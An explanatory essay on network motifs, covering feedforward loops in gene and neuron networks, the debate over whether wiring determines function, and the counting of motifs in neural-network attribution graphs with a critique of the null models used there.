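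Connections between neurons can excite or inhibit, but the early counts did not distinguish the two. In *Signed motif analysis of the Caenorhabditis elegans neuronal network*, Szilagyi, Gulyas and colleagues (2026) used the chemicals that each neuron releases and the receptors on its partners to predict which connections excite and which inhibit. Their network has 297 neurons and 3,638 connections, of which 1,555 are excitatory, 553 inhibitory and 1,530 unknown. Treating these as three kinds of connection increases the number of three-node patterns from 13 to 710.

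Their null model keeps the worm's actual wiring and shuffles the chemicals among the neurons. It therefore tests whether the signs are arranged unusually on that wiring, not whether the wiring itself contains more loops than expected by chance. But the physical clustering of connections can't produce a false excess, because every shuffled network has the same clustering.

Among the loops Szilagyi and colleagues examined, negative feedback loops were the most overrepresented, with a Z-score of 5.1. Disinhibitory feedback loops, in which two of the three connections are inhibitory, came next at 4.5, followed by two kinds of incoherent feedforward loop at 4.2 and 3.1. The coherent feedforward loop with three excitatory connections also scored 3.1, but its count fell significantly when they changed 10 percent of the signs at random to imitate prediction errors, so they advise against treating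 it as a core feature of the worm. The choice of null model mattered here too, since shuffling the signs directly instead of the chemicals raised the number of overrepresented patterns from 38 to 147.

This makes the worm look rather different from *E. coli*, where 34 of the 40 feedforward loops are coherent. The two networks share the feedforward loop as a motif if the signs of the connections are ignored, but the better-supported loops in the worm are incoherent.

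## Testing what a network motif does in a cell

Counting can show that a network has unusually many feedforward loops, but not what the loops do. Shen-Orr and colleagues, who reported the count for *E. coli*, argued in the same paper that a coherent feedforward loop can switch on a gene in response to a lasting signal but not a brief one, which would help a bacterium whose surroundings fluctuate. Biologists have since tested this idea with equations, experiments on living bacteria and comparisons between species.

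### The delay predicted by the equations

Shen-Orr and colleagues modeled a loop in which X activates Y, and X and Y both activate Z. The amounts of the proteins Y and Z change according to

dY/dt = F(X) − Y

dZ/dt = F(X) × F(Y) − Z,

where F is 1 if the amount in brackets is at least 0.5, and 0 otherwise. The product F(X) × F(Y) is an AND gate: the cell makes Z only while X and Y are both above the threshold. The terms −Y and −Z describe the loss of protein at a rate of 1, so one unit of time is one protein lifetime.

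Suppose X jumps from 0 to 1 at time 0. Y then rises as

Y(t) = 1 − e^(−t),

and reaches 0.5 at t = ln 2, or about 0.69. The cell makes no Z before then. If X switches off earlier, Y falls again without having reached the threshold, so the pulse produces no Z at all. A pulse of length D that lasts longer than ln 2 brings Z to a peak of 1 − 2e^(−D). For D = 1 the peak is 0.26, compared with 0.63 if X controlled Z alone. For D = 3 the two peaks are 0.90 and 0.95, so the loop hardly affects the response to a long pulse.

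When X disappears, however, F(X) drops to 0 and production of Z stops at once, although the Z already in the cell takes time to decay. Biologists call this a sign-sensitive delay, because production is delayed when X appears but not when it disappears. A simple cascade, in which X activates Y and only Y activates Z, also fails to respond to short pulses, but it shuts down slowly because production of Z continues until Y falls below its threshold.

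If an OR gate replaces the AND gate, either X or Y is enough to produce Z, so production starts as soon as X appears. After a long signal ends, Y takes ln 2 to decay from 1 to 0.5, and the cell keeps making Z during that time. The delay has moved from switching on to switching off, although every arrow and sign is the same. The table compares the circuits, including their responses to a short pulse of X and to a short gap in a steady signal.

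| Circuit | Delay before production of Z starts | Delay before it stops | Pulse of X lasting 0.5 | Gap in X lasting 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X acts on Z alone | 0 | 0 | Z produced | Production interrupted |
| Cascade | 0.69 | 0.69 | No Z | Production continues |
| Feedforward loop, AND gate | 0.69 | 0 | No Z | Production interrupted |
| Feedforward loop, OR gate | 0 | 0.69 | Z produced | Production continues |

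The length of the delay depends on the threshold at which Z responds to Y. If that threshold is T instead of 0.5, the AND gate delays switching on by ln(1/(1 − T)) and the OR gate delays switching off by ln(1/T). With T = 0.1 these delays are 0.11 and 2.3, and with T = 0.9 they are reversed. An AND loop with a low threshold therefore filters out almost nothing. *Nonlinear delay differential equations and their application to modeling biological network motifs* (2021) similarly traces the loop's main behaviors to the difference in delay between the two routes and to the logic at Z, neither of which is shown in a wiring diagram.

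### Experiments in living bacteria

*E. coli* can feed on the sugar arabinose but prefers glucose. Its genes for using arabinose form a coherent feedforward loop. X is CRP, a transcription factor that becomes active when the cell runs short of glucose and accumulates a small molecule, cAMP. Y is AraC, which becomes active when it binds arabinose. CRP raises the production of AraC, and the cell needs both to switch on Z, a group of genes for breaking down arabinose.

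In *The coherent feedforward loop serves as a sign-sensitive delay element*, Mangan, Zaslaver and Alon (2003) changed the cAMP level in steps and tracked the response with a fluorescent protein. They found the sign-sensitive delay that the model predicts. For comparison, they used the genes for digesting lactose, which also need CRP, but CRP doesn't control the second regulator of those genes. This is a reasonable control, but the two sets of genes differ in more than one regulatory link.

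Alon's group did similar experiments on two other circuits. One controls the genes for building flagella, the filaments bacteria swim with. Its two activators combine through an OR gate, so the delay should come when the signal switches off. The control was more direct this time because the group deleted the gene for Y and measured the same target.

The other circuit handles the sugar galactose and is an incoherent loop, in which CRP activates both the galactose genes and a repressor of them. Mangan, Itzkovitz and colleagues (2006) reported in *The Incoherent Feed-forward Loop Accelerates the Response-time of the gal System* that this speeds up the response. A variation on the equations above explains how. Suppose that once Y passes its threshold, it halves the production of Z. Z rises at full speed until it reaches 0.5 at t = ln 2, when Y cuts production to exactly the rate needed to keep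 Z there. Z gets to half its final level after 0.29 time units, whereas a gene with the lower production rate from the start would need 0.69.

The group had judged the match between model and data largely by eye. Domedel-Puig, Pournara and Wernisch (2010), in *Statistical model comparison applied to common network motifs*, reanalyzed the three sets of measurements more formally. They fitted several models to each set and calculated the evidence for each model, a measure that is higher when the model fits well and lower when it is more flexible than necessary to fit the data. The table gives the natural logarithm of the evidence, so each one-point lead multiplies the odds in a model's favor by about 2.7.

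| Circuit | Control without a loop | Coherent loop, AND | Coherent loop, OR | Incoherent loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabinose | 51.2 | 75.0 | 72.3 | 51.9 |
| Flagella | −16.2 | −264.6 | −73.8 | −∞ |
| Galactose | −8.7 | −13.3 | −4.5 | −0.4 |

For arabinose, both coherent loops scored far better than the control. The choice of gate is much less certain. The AND gate scored better than the OR gate by a factor of about 15 on this measure, but the OR gate scored better on two other measures that Domedel-Puig and colleagues calculated. For galactose, the expected incoherent loop scored best, but there were only 15 data points, all from switching on.

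The control, in which X alone acts on the target, fit the flagella data better than the loop did. Domedel-Puig and colleagues then added explicit time delays to the loop. One of these versions did slightly better than the control on one measure but worse on the main one. They suspect that the real circuit has parts that the model leaves out. The simple OR loop describes the measurements poorly, although these results don't refute the reported delay.

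The timing of the arabinose response may not come from the feedforward loop alone. Madar, Dekel and colleagues (2011), in *Negative auto-regulation increases the input dynamic-range of the arabinose system*, studied another motif in the same circuit, a transcription factor that represses its own production, and they list faster responses among its possible effects. According to *Single Cell Kinetics of Phenotypic Switching in the Arabinose Utilization System* (2014), each cell switches the arabinose genes on abruptly after its own delay, and the delays become longer and more variable when arabinose is scarce. The 2003 experiment used plenty of arabinose, which kept these delays small, but in nature they could well matter more than the loop.

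Some circuits behave like a feedforward loop but wouldn't be counted as one. In *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a relative of *E. coli*, a regulator called PhoP controls genes for resistance to the antibiotic polymyxin B both directly and through a second protein. Once the cell has made another regulator of these genes, that protein activates it. *Evolution and Dynamics of Regulatory Architectures Controlling Polymyxin B Resistance* (2008) describes this circuit as qualitatively equivalent to an OR loop, which can delay switching off. But the activation is an interaction between proteins, so a map of which transcription factors regulate which genes would omit it.

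All of these experiments looked at one circuit at a time. In *Large-Scale Functional Analysis of CRP-Mediated Feed-Forward Loops*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2018) examined all 393 *E. coli* loops in the databases that have CRP in the X position. They used a strain that can neither make nor export cAMP, which let them set the cAMP level and measure gene activity at a range of doses. The target gene responded clearly in 202 of the loops.

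Feedforward loops come in eight types, depending on which arrows activate and which repress, but the type predicted the response poorly. Loops with three activating arrows occurred both among genes whose activity rose with cAMP and among genes whose activity fell. One group of genes with a switch-like increase contained four types of loop, two coherent and two incoherent. In all four types, CRP activates the target directly, so the direct arrow may explain more of the response than the loop does. In half of the 202 loops, CRP also acted on the target through at least one more transcription factor, which makes it harder to attribute a response to any single loop. The experiment varied the dose of the signal but not its duration, so it doesn't test the predicted delay.

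### Whether wiring determines function

The AND and OR loops show that two circuits with the same wiring can behave in opposite ways. *Network motifs: structure does not determine function* (Ingram, Stumpf and Stark, 2006) explores how general this is using the bi-fan, a circuit in which two sources share two targets. It models four versions from yeast, which differ in which arrows activate and which repress, and a fifth added for the study. Each model has about 30 equations for the binding of transcription factors and the production of RNA and protein, with the same rate constants throughout.

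Under steady inputs, one version passed its two inputs on to its two outputs. Two others had the same arrows, all activating, but one worked as an AND gate and the other as an OR gate. Responses to hour-long pulses varied just as much. Ingram and colleagues concluded that the bi-fan has no characteristic behavior and that biologists would need to measure binding rates and timing to predict what a particular one does. Recording the signs of the arrows would distinguish some of the five versions, but not the AND gate from the OR gate.

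Payne and Wagner (2015) ran a much larger survey in *Function does not follow form in gene regulatory circuits*. They used a Boolean model, in which each gene is either on or off and a fixed rule sets its next state from the current states of all three genes. The three genes have eight possible joint states, so each gene's rule has eight entries and a complete circuit needs 24. That gives 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, possible circuits, and they ran every one from all eight starting states. The circuits fall into 104 wiring patterns when signs are ignored. Payne and Wagner call all of these patterns motifs, whether or not they are unusually common.

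They defined a function as a starting state paired with the stable state that the circuit reaches from it. Since a circuit may have to do different things under different conditions, they also counted sets of such pairs as functions, for a total of 32,399 possible functions. Every wiring pattern could perform at least 12 of them, and the median pattern could perform 994. Even for the most heavily connected pattern, the most common function accounted for only about 2 percent of the circuits.

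The feedforward loop could perform 64 functions, each a pairing of one of eight starting states with one of eight final states. The loop contains no feedback, so under any given set of rules it always settles into the same state, wherever it starts. Three genes with no arrows between them can produce the same 64 pairs, so the count doesn't measure what the loop's wiring adds. It also leaves out the delay in Z's response, because it covers only where the circuit starts and ends.

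Payne and Wagner also found the reverse, that most functions don't require a particular wiring. Wiring matters more when one circuit has several jobs. On average, 89 percent of the patterns could perform a given function that consists of a single pair, but only 42 percent could perform one with two pairs. For 23 percent of all the functions, only one pattern worked.

Ahnert and Fink (2016), in *Form and function in gene regulatory networks*, replied that this definition of function was too specific. They used the same Boolean model but ignored which states a circuit passes through and looked only at the overall shape of its behavior. One of their measures is the number of different cycle lengths a pattern can produce, where a stable state counts as a cycle of length 1. The other is the basin entropy,

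S = −Σ s ln s,

where each s is the share of starting states that lead to one particular stable state or cycle. If every start leads to the same place, S is 0. If the shares are 1/8, 1/8, 3/8 and 3/8, it is about 1.26.

On these measures, the feedforward loop differs sharply from the three-node feedback loop, in which X acts on Y, Y on Z and Z on X. A feedforward loop has 2 × 4 × 16 = 128 possible sets of rules, because X has no inputs, Y has one and Z has two. Under all 128, every starting state leads to a single stable state, so S is always 0. The feedback loop has 64 sets of rules. Some give it several stable states, and others make it repeat a cycle of two, three or six states.

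A feedforward loop can't store a memory or oscillate by itself, because memory requires more than one stable state and oscillation requires a cycle of more than one state. Knowing the wiring therefore rules out some functions, even if it doesn't identify the actual one. However, a simple cascade and feedforward loops with AND and OR gates all have a basin entropy of 0, so Ahnert and Fink's measures can't distinguish these circuits, which Shen-Orr and colleagues wanted to tell apart.

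Ahnert and Fink also compared their measures with the frequency of the 13 three-node patterns in four networks: gene networks for fruit fly and sea urchin development, a signaling network from mammalian cells, and the neurons of *C. elegans*. Patterns with three-node feedback loops had low Z-scores. From one pattern to the next, changes in Z-score correlated negatively with changes in basin entropy (−0.79) and in the number of cycle lengths (−0.82). Ahnert and Fink suggest that feedback loops may be rare because they split a circuit's behavior among several outcomes.

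Prill, Iglesias and Levchenko (2005), in *Dynamic Properties of Network Motifs Contribute to Biological Network Organization*, had made the related proposal that the need for stability helped to shape the five biological networks they studied. They calculated the probability that a pattern returns smoothly to its resting state after a small disturbance when the strengths of its connections are unknown. This probability was 1 for patterns without feedback, about 0.4 for patterns with one two-node feedback loop and below 0.2 for more complicated ones. In the five networks, the more stable patterns tended to be overrepresented relative to others with the same number of arrows. Van Nes and colleagues later found no support for a preference for stable patterns in yeast's metabolic network.

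Both arguments rest on correlations, and at least part of the pattern has a simpler explanation. Konagurthu and Lesk considered a hub with 2 incoming and 20 outgoing arrows. If a new arrow appears at random between two of the hub's neighbors, it completes a feedforward loop 91 percent of the time and a feedback loop only 9 percent. Gene networks have many hubs like this, so feedback loops would be scarce even if they did cells no harm.

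### Selection or by-product

If cells depend on a motif, natural selection should tend to preserve it. Mazurie, Bottani and Vergassola (2005), in *An evolutionary and functional assessment of regulatory network motifs*, looked for signs of this in baker's yeast, using a network that combines gene regulation with physical contacts between proteins. For each group of three connected genes, they counted how many of four related yeast species had some of the genes but not all. A low count suggests that the genes work as a unit, so a species tends to keep or lose them together.

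The 481 three-gene motif copies did no better on this test than the 9,962 connected groups as a whole. Both differed clearly from genes picked at random, so the test can detect some kinds of relationship. But it checks only whether the genes are present, not how they are connected. Selection could preserve a loop's wiring without affecting this count, and two species could share all three genes but connect them differently.

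Mazurie and colleagues also went through well-studied yeast pathways to see whether the motifs in them did anything important. In none of these cases did the main processing of signals depend on the motifs. Two of the pathways show how a motif can be present in a diagram without working as one:

- In the pathway for making the amino acid methionine, three proteins always act together as a single complex. The database lists them separately, so the network contains motifs that don't exist in the cell.
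- In the system that protects yeast from toxic substances, two related transcription factors, PDR1 and PDR3, form eight feedforward loops with their shared targets. But the two respond to different signals and needn't be active at the same time. The regulation between them is weak, and there is no evidence that they cooperate at the targets. The loops therefore lack the conditions for a delay. They probably exist because one ancestral gene was duplicated and both copies kept their targets.

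Mazurie and colleagues acknowledge that these are only a handful of cases and that others might turn out differently. They also point out that all but four of the 504 motif copies in their network shared genes or connections with another copy, which makes it doubtful that each one works as a separate module.

*Evolutionary conservation and over-representation of functionally enriched network patterns* (Meshi, Shlomi and Ruppin, 2007) reports a larger-scale test in yeast. The study took the parts of yeast's gene network that are active under five conditions, such as cell division and stress, and asked whether the three genes in a pattern tend to belong to the same biological process. The feedforward loop was overrepresented in three of the five networks, but its genes shared a process unusually often in only one. Under stress and similar conditions, the patterns whose genes did share a process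 consisted mostly of recently evolved genes.

Meshi and colleagues concluded that overrepresentation is a poor way to find functional patterns. Their result counts against using it as a shortcut, but checking whether genes share a process is an imperfect test of function. A loop could delay a response even if databases assign its three genes to different processes.

In 2006 Cordero and Hogeweg, and separately Solé and Valverde, argued that common motifs could be a by-product of how genomes change rather than a result of selection. Duplicated genes can keep their old connections, and mutations then add and remove others, so a motif can become common without giving the cell any advantage.

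Konagurthu and Lesk counted 997 feedforward loops in their yeast data, and 961 of them fall into 114 clusters. Within each cluster, all the loops have the same X and the same Y. When two hubs share many targets, a single new arrow between them makes every shared target the Z of a feedforward loop, so loops can accumulate quickly. The count would rise by the same amount whether selection favored that arrow for its effect on one target or didn't favor it at all.

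Protein networks offer a parallel, although the evidence concerns modules (large groups of densely connected proteins) rather than motifs. *In Search of the Biological Significance of Modular Structures in Protein Networks* (Wang and Zhang, 2007) found that yeast's protein network is much more modular than rewired versions of it. But belonging to the same module explained less than 0.1 percent of the variation in whether two proteins shared a function, and yeast and fly modules were no more alike than expected by chance. Modules also formed in a simulation where networks grew by gene duplication, without any selection for them.

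The best-known evidence on the other side comes from Conant and Wagner, who asked in 2003 whether the copies of a motif descend from one ancestral circuit. According to Meshi and colleagues, they found that the copies in *E. coli* and yeast probably did not arise by repeated duplication of one pattern. Unrelated genes had independently become connected in the same way, which Conant and Wagner called convergent evolution. In animals and plants, convergence is often a sign of adaptation, as with eyes, which evolved many times because seeing is useful.

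The inference is weaker for circuits with only three genes. Conant and Wagner's finding is evidence against the duplication of whole circuits, but the by-product explanations mostly involve changes to single genes and single connections. If these changes favor feedforward loops in every genome, the same pattern will keep appearing among unrelated genes without being useful.

In 2019, Xiong and colleagues tested the adaptive explanation more directly by simulating the evolution of gene networks with realistic noise. Feedforward loops evolved readily when selection favored networks that didn't respond to short, misleading signals, but not in control runs without that selection. This makes it plausible that selection produced some of the loops found in real cells. A four-gene pattern also evolved to filter out those signals, so selection for the same function can produce different wiring.

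Both explanations can be right about different loops. Selection may maintain the arabinose loop for its delay, and most of the loops around large hubs may be by-products. Most of the evolutionary studies report averages over hundreds of loops, which can't separate the two groups.

### Motifs as hypotheses

Biologists still use the functional names. *A meta-analysis of Boolean network models reveals design principles*, a 2024 study of 122 published models of gene networks, describes network motifs as patterns that "often carry out a certain function" and repeats that coherent loops may act as sign-sensitive delays. The study set aside loops whose type couldn't be determined because at least one of their arrows activates under some conditions and represses under others.

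Recent work pays more attention to what surrounds a motif. Gorochowski, Grierson and di Bernardo (2018), in *Organization of feed-forward loop motifs reveals architectural principles*, note that researchers have analyzed many motifs in isolation but know less about how they work together. They found that how feedforward loops connect to one another varies between kinds of network, so two networks with the same number of loops may use them differently.

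Other research examines which behaviors a cell can reach with the signals it has. *The Dynamics of Inducible Genetic Circuits* (Yang, Rousseau and colleagues, 2026) models how small molecules such as cAMP change the active share of a transcription factor, which has a minimum and a maximum. A gene that activates itself can have two stable states in theory, but the cell will never use both if the signal can't move the active share into the right range.

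A feedforward loop in a wiring diagram is therefore a reason to run an experiment. The first step is to check whether X and Y are active at the same time and whether X changes Y enough to matter. The PDR loops in yeast would fail this check. An experimenter can then use the logic at Z to predict whether a delay should come at the start or the end of a signal, and Y's threshold and lifetime to predict how long it should last. Removing the connection from X to Y should eliminate the delay. If it does, the loop causes the delay in that circuit, but finding out whether the delay benefits the cell requires another experiment, comparing the growth of cells with and without the connection under fluctuating conditions.

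## Counting wiring patterns in trained neural networks

Researchers need a wiring diagram to count motifs. Biologists assembled theirs from databases and published experiments. In an artificial network, anyone with access to the model can read every weight, but there are so many connections that researchers have to choose which to ignore before counting. That choice affects which patterns turn out to be common.

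### Motifs in a small trained network

Zambra, Testolin and Maritan (2019) made an early attempt to count these patterns in *Emergence of Network Motifs in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a network whose four layers had 31, 20, 10 and 4 neurons to sort artificial data into four classes. Each neuron connected to every neuron in the next layer, for a total of 860 connections. To get a sparser graph, they fitted a normal distribution to the weights and dropped those near zero, where the curve was at least 55 percent of its peak height. If the weights followed the curve exactly, this would remove about 73 percent of them. They then used standard motif software to count patterns of four and six neurons.

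Zambra and colleagues tried three methods for choosing the starting weights, and the same two four-neuron patterns had the highest Z-scores with all three. Both patterns are also common in the protein networks that relay signals inside cells, and the researchers suggested that the two kinds of network might process information in similar ways.

But with two of the three methods, these patterns already stood out before training. Zambra and colleagues acknowledged that the layered architecture might produce them regardless of what the network learns, which seems likely. Connections in their network run only from one layer to the next, so three neurons can never form a triangle. This rules out the feedforward loop, the best-supported motif in *E. coli*. If the randomized networks didn't keep the layers, they would contain triangles and other patterns that the real network can't have, and the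 patterns that do fit the layers would look unusually common in the real network.

### How an attribution graph is built

Attribution graphs offer a different way to thin out the diagram. They describe a single prompt, so they can leave out every feature that was inactive on it. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed the version that most later work uses, at the AI company Anthropic. It has four steps:

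1. Train a cross-layer transcoder on the model. Like a sparse autoencoder, this auxiliary network uses a few active features out of many. But instead of rebuilding a layer's activations, it predicts the outputs of the MLP blocks, and a feature that reads from one layer can contribute to the outputs of that layer and all later ones.
2. Run the model on a prompt and put the transcoder's features in place of the MLP blocks. Freeze the attention patterns (how much weight each head gives to each token) at their values for this prompt. Add error terms for whatever the transcoder got wrong, so that the final output matches the original exactly.
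3. Draw a node for each active feature at each token position, and for the input tokens, the error terms and the likeliest outputs. The arrow from a source s to a target t has the strength a(s) × w(s→t), where a(s) is the activation of s and w(s→t) is the combined weight of all the direct routes between them. Since the attention patterns are frozen, these contributions simply add up to the target's total input.
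4. Prune the graph, which can have millions of arrows even for a short prompt.

For the pruning, a program ignores the signs of the arrows and rescales them so that the arrows into each node add up to 1. If the matrix A holds these rescaled strengths, then A² holds the strengths of all two-step routes, A³ those of all three-step routes, and so on. The total influence of each node on each other node is

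B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I,

where I is the identity matrix. Suppose an output Z gets half of its input from X and half from Y, and Y gets 60 percent of its input from X. The influence of X on Z is then 0.5 directly plus 0.5 × 0.6 through Y, or 0.8 in total, while the influence of Y is 0.5. The program keeps the most influential nodes, up to about 80 percent of the total influence on the output, and then the arrows that carry about 98 percent of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one five-hundredth of the arrows. Ameisen and colleagues chose these thresholds by hand. For one of their prompts, the default left 55 nodes, and raising the node threshold to 90 percent left 137.

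The result describes the model with the transcoder in it, which may work differently from the original. To check, Ameisen and colleagues ablated features on 20 prompts and compared the effects on other features with the influence the graphs predicted. The rank correlation was 0.72, so the graphs are a decent guide to the original model but don't replace intervening in it.

The most important property of these graphs for motif counting is that their arrows run only from earlier layers to later ones, so there are no feedback loops or two-way connections.

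### The loop from Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. In their introductory example, the model completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph connects features for Dallas to features for Texas, and those to features that promote the answer "Austin". It also has direct positive connections from the Dallas features to the Austin features. Lindsey and colleagues point out that this is a coherent feedforward loop in Alon's classification of motifs. They found such shortcuts in many of their graphs.

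Their interventions support the route through Texas. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the features for naming a capital. Suppressing the Texas features and activating features for California instead made the model answer "Sacramento". These experiments are weaker evidence for the shortcut. A more direct test would be to inhibit the Dallas features while holding the Texas features at their normal level, and see whether the Austin features still weaken.

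Each node in this loop is a set of features that Lindsey and colleagues grouped by hand because the features had related meanings and similar roles. A program that counts motifs in the underlying graph works with the individual features. If three Dallas features, four Texas features and two Austin features were all connected in this way, it would count 24 loops instead of one.

The loop also can't produce the delay that the arabinose loop produces in *E. coli*. That delay depends on protein Y building up while the signal lasts, but a transformer computes each feature only once when it processes a token, so a signal can't be brief or lasting in this sense. The question of how the two routes combine still applies. A feature becomes active when its total input passes a threshold, so the Austin features might need both routes or only one, depending on the threshold. The wiring doesn't determine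 which, just as it doesn't distinguish AND gates from OR gates in a gene network.

### A count over 99 attribution graphs

Lindsey and colleagues pointed out feedforward loops but didn't compare their number with a null model. Michael J. Kenney has since made that comparison with a tool called Circuit-Motifs. Neuronpedia (2026), an online platform for interpretability research, lists the tool among its community projects. Kenney's analysis is one person's informal write-up, so it needs more checking than a research paper would.

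Kenney counted three-node patterns in 99 attribution graphs for prompts about arithmetic, code, facts, safety and other subjects. The graphs had between 24 and 433 nodes, and Kenney compared each with 1,000 rewired versions. The feedforward loop was more common than expected in every graph, with a mean Z-score of 25.7, compared with 10 for *E. coli*. Kenney also ran one prompt through Claude Haiku, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B, which come from three different companies, and found similar Z-score profiles. The feedforward loop therefore appears to recur across tasks and models.

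However, these graphs have many feedforward loops partly because they contain no cycles. If the directions were random, a quarter of all triangles of one-way connections would be feedback loops, but in a graph without cycles every triangle is a feedforward loop. The comparison with rewired graphs is therefore fair only if those graphs have no cycles either.

Kenney describes the rewired graphs as keeping both the number of arrows at each node and the arrows' forward direction, but the reported results contradict the claim about direction. Feedback loops were significantly rarer than expected in 98 percent of the graphs. The real graphs contained none, so the rewired graphs must have contained some. Otherwise, the mean and standard deviation would both have been zero, and the Z-score would have been undefined rather than negative.

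A second result also suggests that the program lost the order of the layers when it rewired the graphs. Like feedforward loops, open chains, in which X acts on Y and Y on Z but X has no direct arrow to Z, were more common than expected, with a mean Z-score of 19.8. In a graph without cycles, every two-step path is either an open chain or the indirect route of exactly one feedforward loop. The total number of two-step paths depends only on how many arrows enter and leave each node. If rewiring kept these numbers and created no cycles, each added loop would remove one chain, so the two patterns could not both be more common than expected.

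A random network of 1,000 nodes shows roughly how much this matters. The nodes have a fixed order, and each pair is connected with a probability of 3 percent, always from the earlier node to the later one. The network has about 15,000 arrows and no tendency to form loops beyond what the order imposes. The table compares its expected counts with those after rewiring that ignores the order, using the formula from the *E. coli* example and assuming that the counts follow a Poisson distribution.

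| Pattern | Graph with random forward arrows | Rewired without the order | Z-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward loop | 4,500 | 4,000 ± 63 | 8 |
| Feedback loop | 0 | 330 ± 18 | −18 |

The excess of feedforward loops is only an eighth because rewiring preserves part of the order, leaving early nodes with mostly outgoing arrows and late nodes with mostly incoming ones. Even so, the Z-score is about 8, and it would be around 20 with twice as many arrows. The attribution graphs differ from this toy graph in size and density, so we can't simply subtract these numbers from the reported score of 25.7, but a large part of that score could come from the missing constraint.

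The similarity between the three models' profiles is also less informative than it looks. Their cosine similarities were 0.86 to 0.91 (1 would mean identical shapes), and the comparison used only one prompt. Kenney's profiles cover 16 patterns, including three in which at least one node is unconnected. Ten of the 16 contain a feedback loop or a two-way connection, so they can't occur in any attribution graph, and rewiring that ignores the order will make these patterns look depleted in every graph. Judging by the reported averages, five of these impossible patterns account for more than half of the squared length of a typical profile. Two graphs with nothing in common except forward arrows would therefore have fairly similar profiles.

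### Null models for graphs without cycles

Suitable null models have existed since at least 2009, when Karrer and Newman published *Random graph models for directed acyclic networks*. Their model puts the nodes in a fixed order, gives each its observed number of incoming and outgoing arrows, and allows arrows to run in only one direction. *Motifs in Directed Acyclic Networks* (Carstens, 2013) noted that this can place several arrows between the same two nodes and proposed alternatives that don't. *Topology of complex networks* (Carstens, 2017) recommends "ordered switching" for networks without cycles.

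Carstens also described the mistake that seems to have affected Kenney's count. The usual rewiring doesn't keep a network free of cycles, which sometimes leads researchers to report cycles as significantly rare. But in the three real networks that Carstens examined, the same patterns counted as motifs under every null model. So the feedforward loop may well be a motif in attribution graphs when someone repeats the count with a suitable null model, though its Z-score would probably be much lower.

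Keeping the order still wouldn't control for distance. Distance made three-way connections common in the grid of randomly connected nodes that Artzy-Randrup and colleagues used to challenge the worm's motifs. In a neural network, the counterpart of distance is the number of layers an arrow spans. Suppose one arrow runs from layer 1 to layer 3 and another from layer 2 to layer 10. Swapping their targets gives arrows from 1 to 10 and from 2 to 3. Both still run forward, and the total span is still ten layers because every node keeps its number of arrows. But the individual spans change from 2 and 8 layers to 9 and 1. This affects the number of feedforward loops, because in every such loop the direct arrow spans exactly as many layers as the two indirect arrows together.

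Token position also affects how features connect. Features at the same position can influence one another directly through the residual stream, but they can influence later positions only through an attention head. If connections cluster within positions, they will form many triangles, as connections between neighboring neurons do in the worm. Kenney's null model, as described, preserves neither the spans nor the positions.

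Some loops may also come from the transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues compared their method with per-layer transcoders, which have a separate set of features for each MLP block. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer version produced a path of seven Copenhagen features, each strengthening the next. The cross-layer version merged them into features in layer 1. If each of the seven features influenced every later one, they would form 35 feedforward loops, although the model would only be repeating one concept. Kenney's comparison of the two methods on 21 prompts is consistent with this. Relative to its null model, the feedforward loop was the most strongly enriched pattern for every prompt with per-layer transcoders, but open chains were more enriched for 13 of the 21 with cross-layer ones.

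Pruning could have a similar effect. In the example with X, Y and Z, X scored highest because it reached the output by two routes. A rule that keeps the most influential nodes may therefore favor nodes that belong to feedforward loops. Rewiring the graph after pruning can't reveal this, because the selection has already happened. To detect it, one would have to randomize something before pruning and then prune again.

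### Controls with random networks

In 2025, Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights, which had learned nothing from text. The resulting features scored about as well on an automated test of interpretability as those from trained transformers. A good score on this test is therefore weak evidence that a feature reflects something the model learned, though the result doesn't show that the features of trained models are illusions. One plausible reason for the similar scores is that text itself has a lot of structure. Each word enters the network as its own list of numbers, and a network with random weights passes on enough of that information for an autoencoder to find a feature for the word.

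Méloux and colleagues argued more generally the same year, in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, that several interpretability methods can produce convincing explanations of random networks. The title compares this to the same problem in a neuroscience experiment, in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. Without a correction for the number of tests, the scans appeared to show brain activity in response to the photographs. Méloux and colleagues argue that researchers should treat an explanation as a statistical estimate to be tested against alternatives.

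*A Path Already Walked* (2026), an anonymous position paper, draws on two decades of similar disputes in the study of brain networks. It argues that a claim about a transformer's graph means little until researchers state what the nodes and arrows are, which prompts they used and what the null model preserves. The null model should preserve the architecture, the density of connections, the number of arrows at each node and the order of the layers. For a first test with attention heads, the paper also suggests preserving the density of connections between each pair of layers, which would remove most of the distance problem. It further argues that the graph statistic should predict the results of new interventions better than a simple count of components does. The paper reports no experiments, so it's unclear which motif claims would meet these requirements.

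Researchers who test circuits by ablation use a related control, removing an equally large set of randomly chosen parts. All of these null models rule out different explanations:

| Null model | What it holds fixed | What it can rule out as the whole explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rewired graph | Number of arrows at each node | Hubs |
| Rewired graph with layer order | The same, and the direction of the arrows | The absence of cycles |
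| Rewired graph with layer order and distance | The same, and the number of arrows between each pair of layers and token positions | Clustering of connections |
| Model with random weights | Architecture, input text and discovery method | Structure that the architecture, the text or the method produces without training |
| Model trained on altered text | The same, and the training procedure and word frequencies | General effects of training |

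### A fair null model for a shared circuit

A catalog needs evidence that two models share a circuit. Testing this requires a null model that estimates how similar the two circuits would look if the models had learned nothing in common about the task. The null model should hold architecture, data statistics and discovery method fixed. Architecture matters because any two transformers have forward connections and a residual stream. Data statistics matter because if two models are trained on similar text, "Dallas" will appear near "Texas" in both training sets, whether or not the models use one to infer the other. The discovery method includes the transcoder, the pruning thresholds, the rule for matching features and the number of attempts the researchers allow themselves.

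Suppose someone claims to have found the Dallas circuit in a second model. As a control, they could give both models random weights, train new transcoders on them, trace the graphs for the answer "Austin" and apply the same matching rule. But random networks can't do the task, so finding the circuit only in the trained models would be fairly weak evidence. A stricter control would be to train models on text in which each state's capital changes at random from one document to the next. These models would learn ordinary English and know that Austin is a city, but they would have no stable fact about the capital of Texas to learn. If the rule still found the circuit in them, the match would reflect something other than knowledge of Texas's capital.

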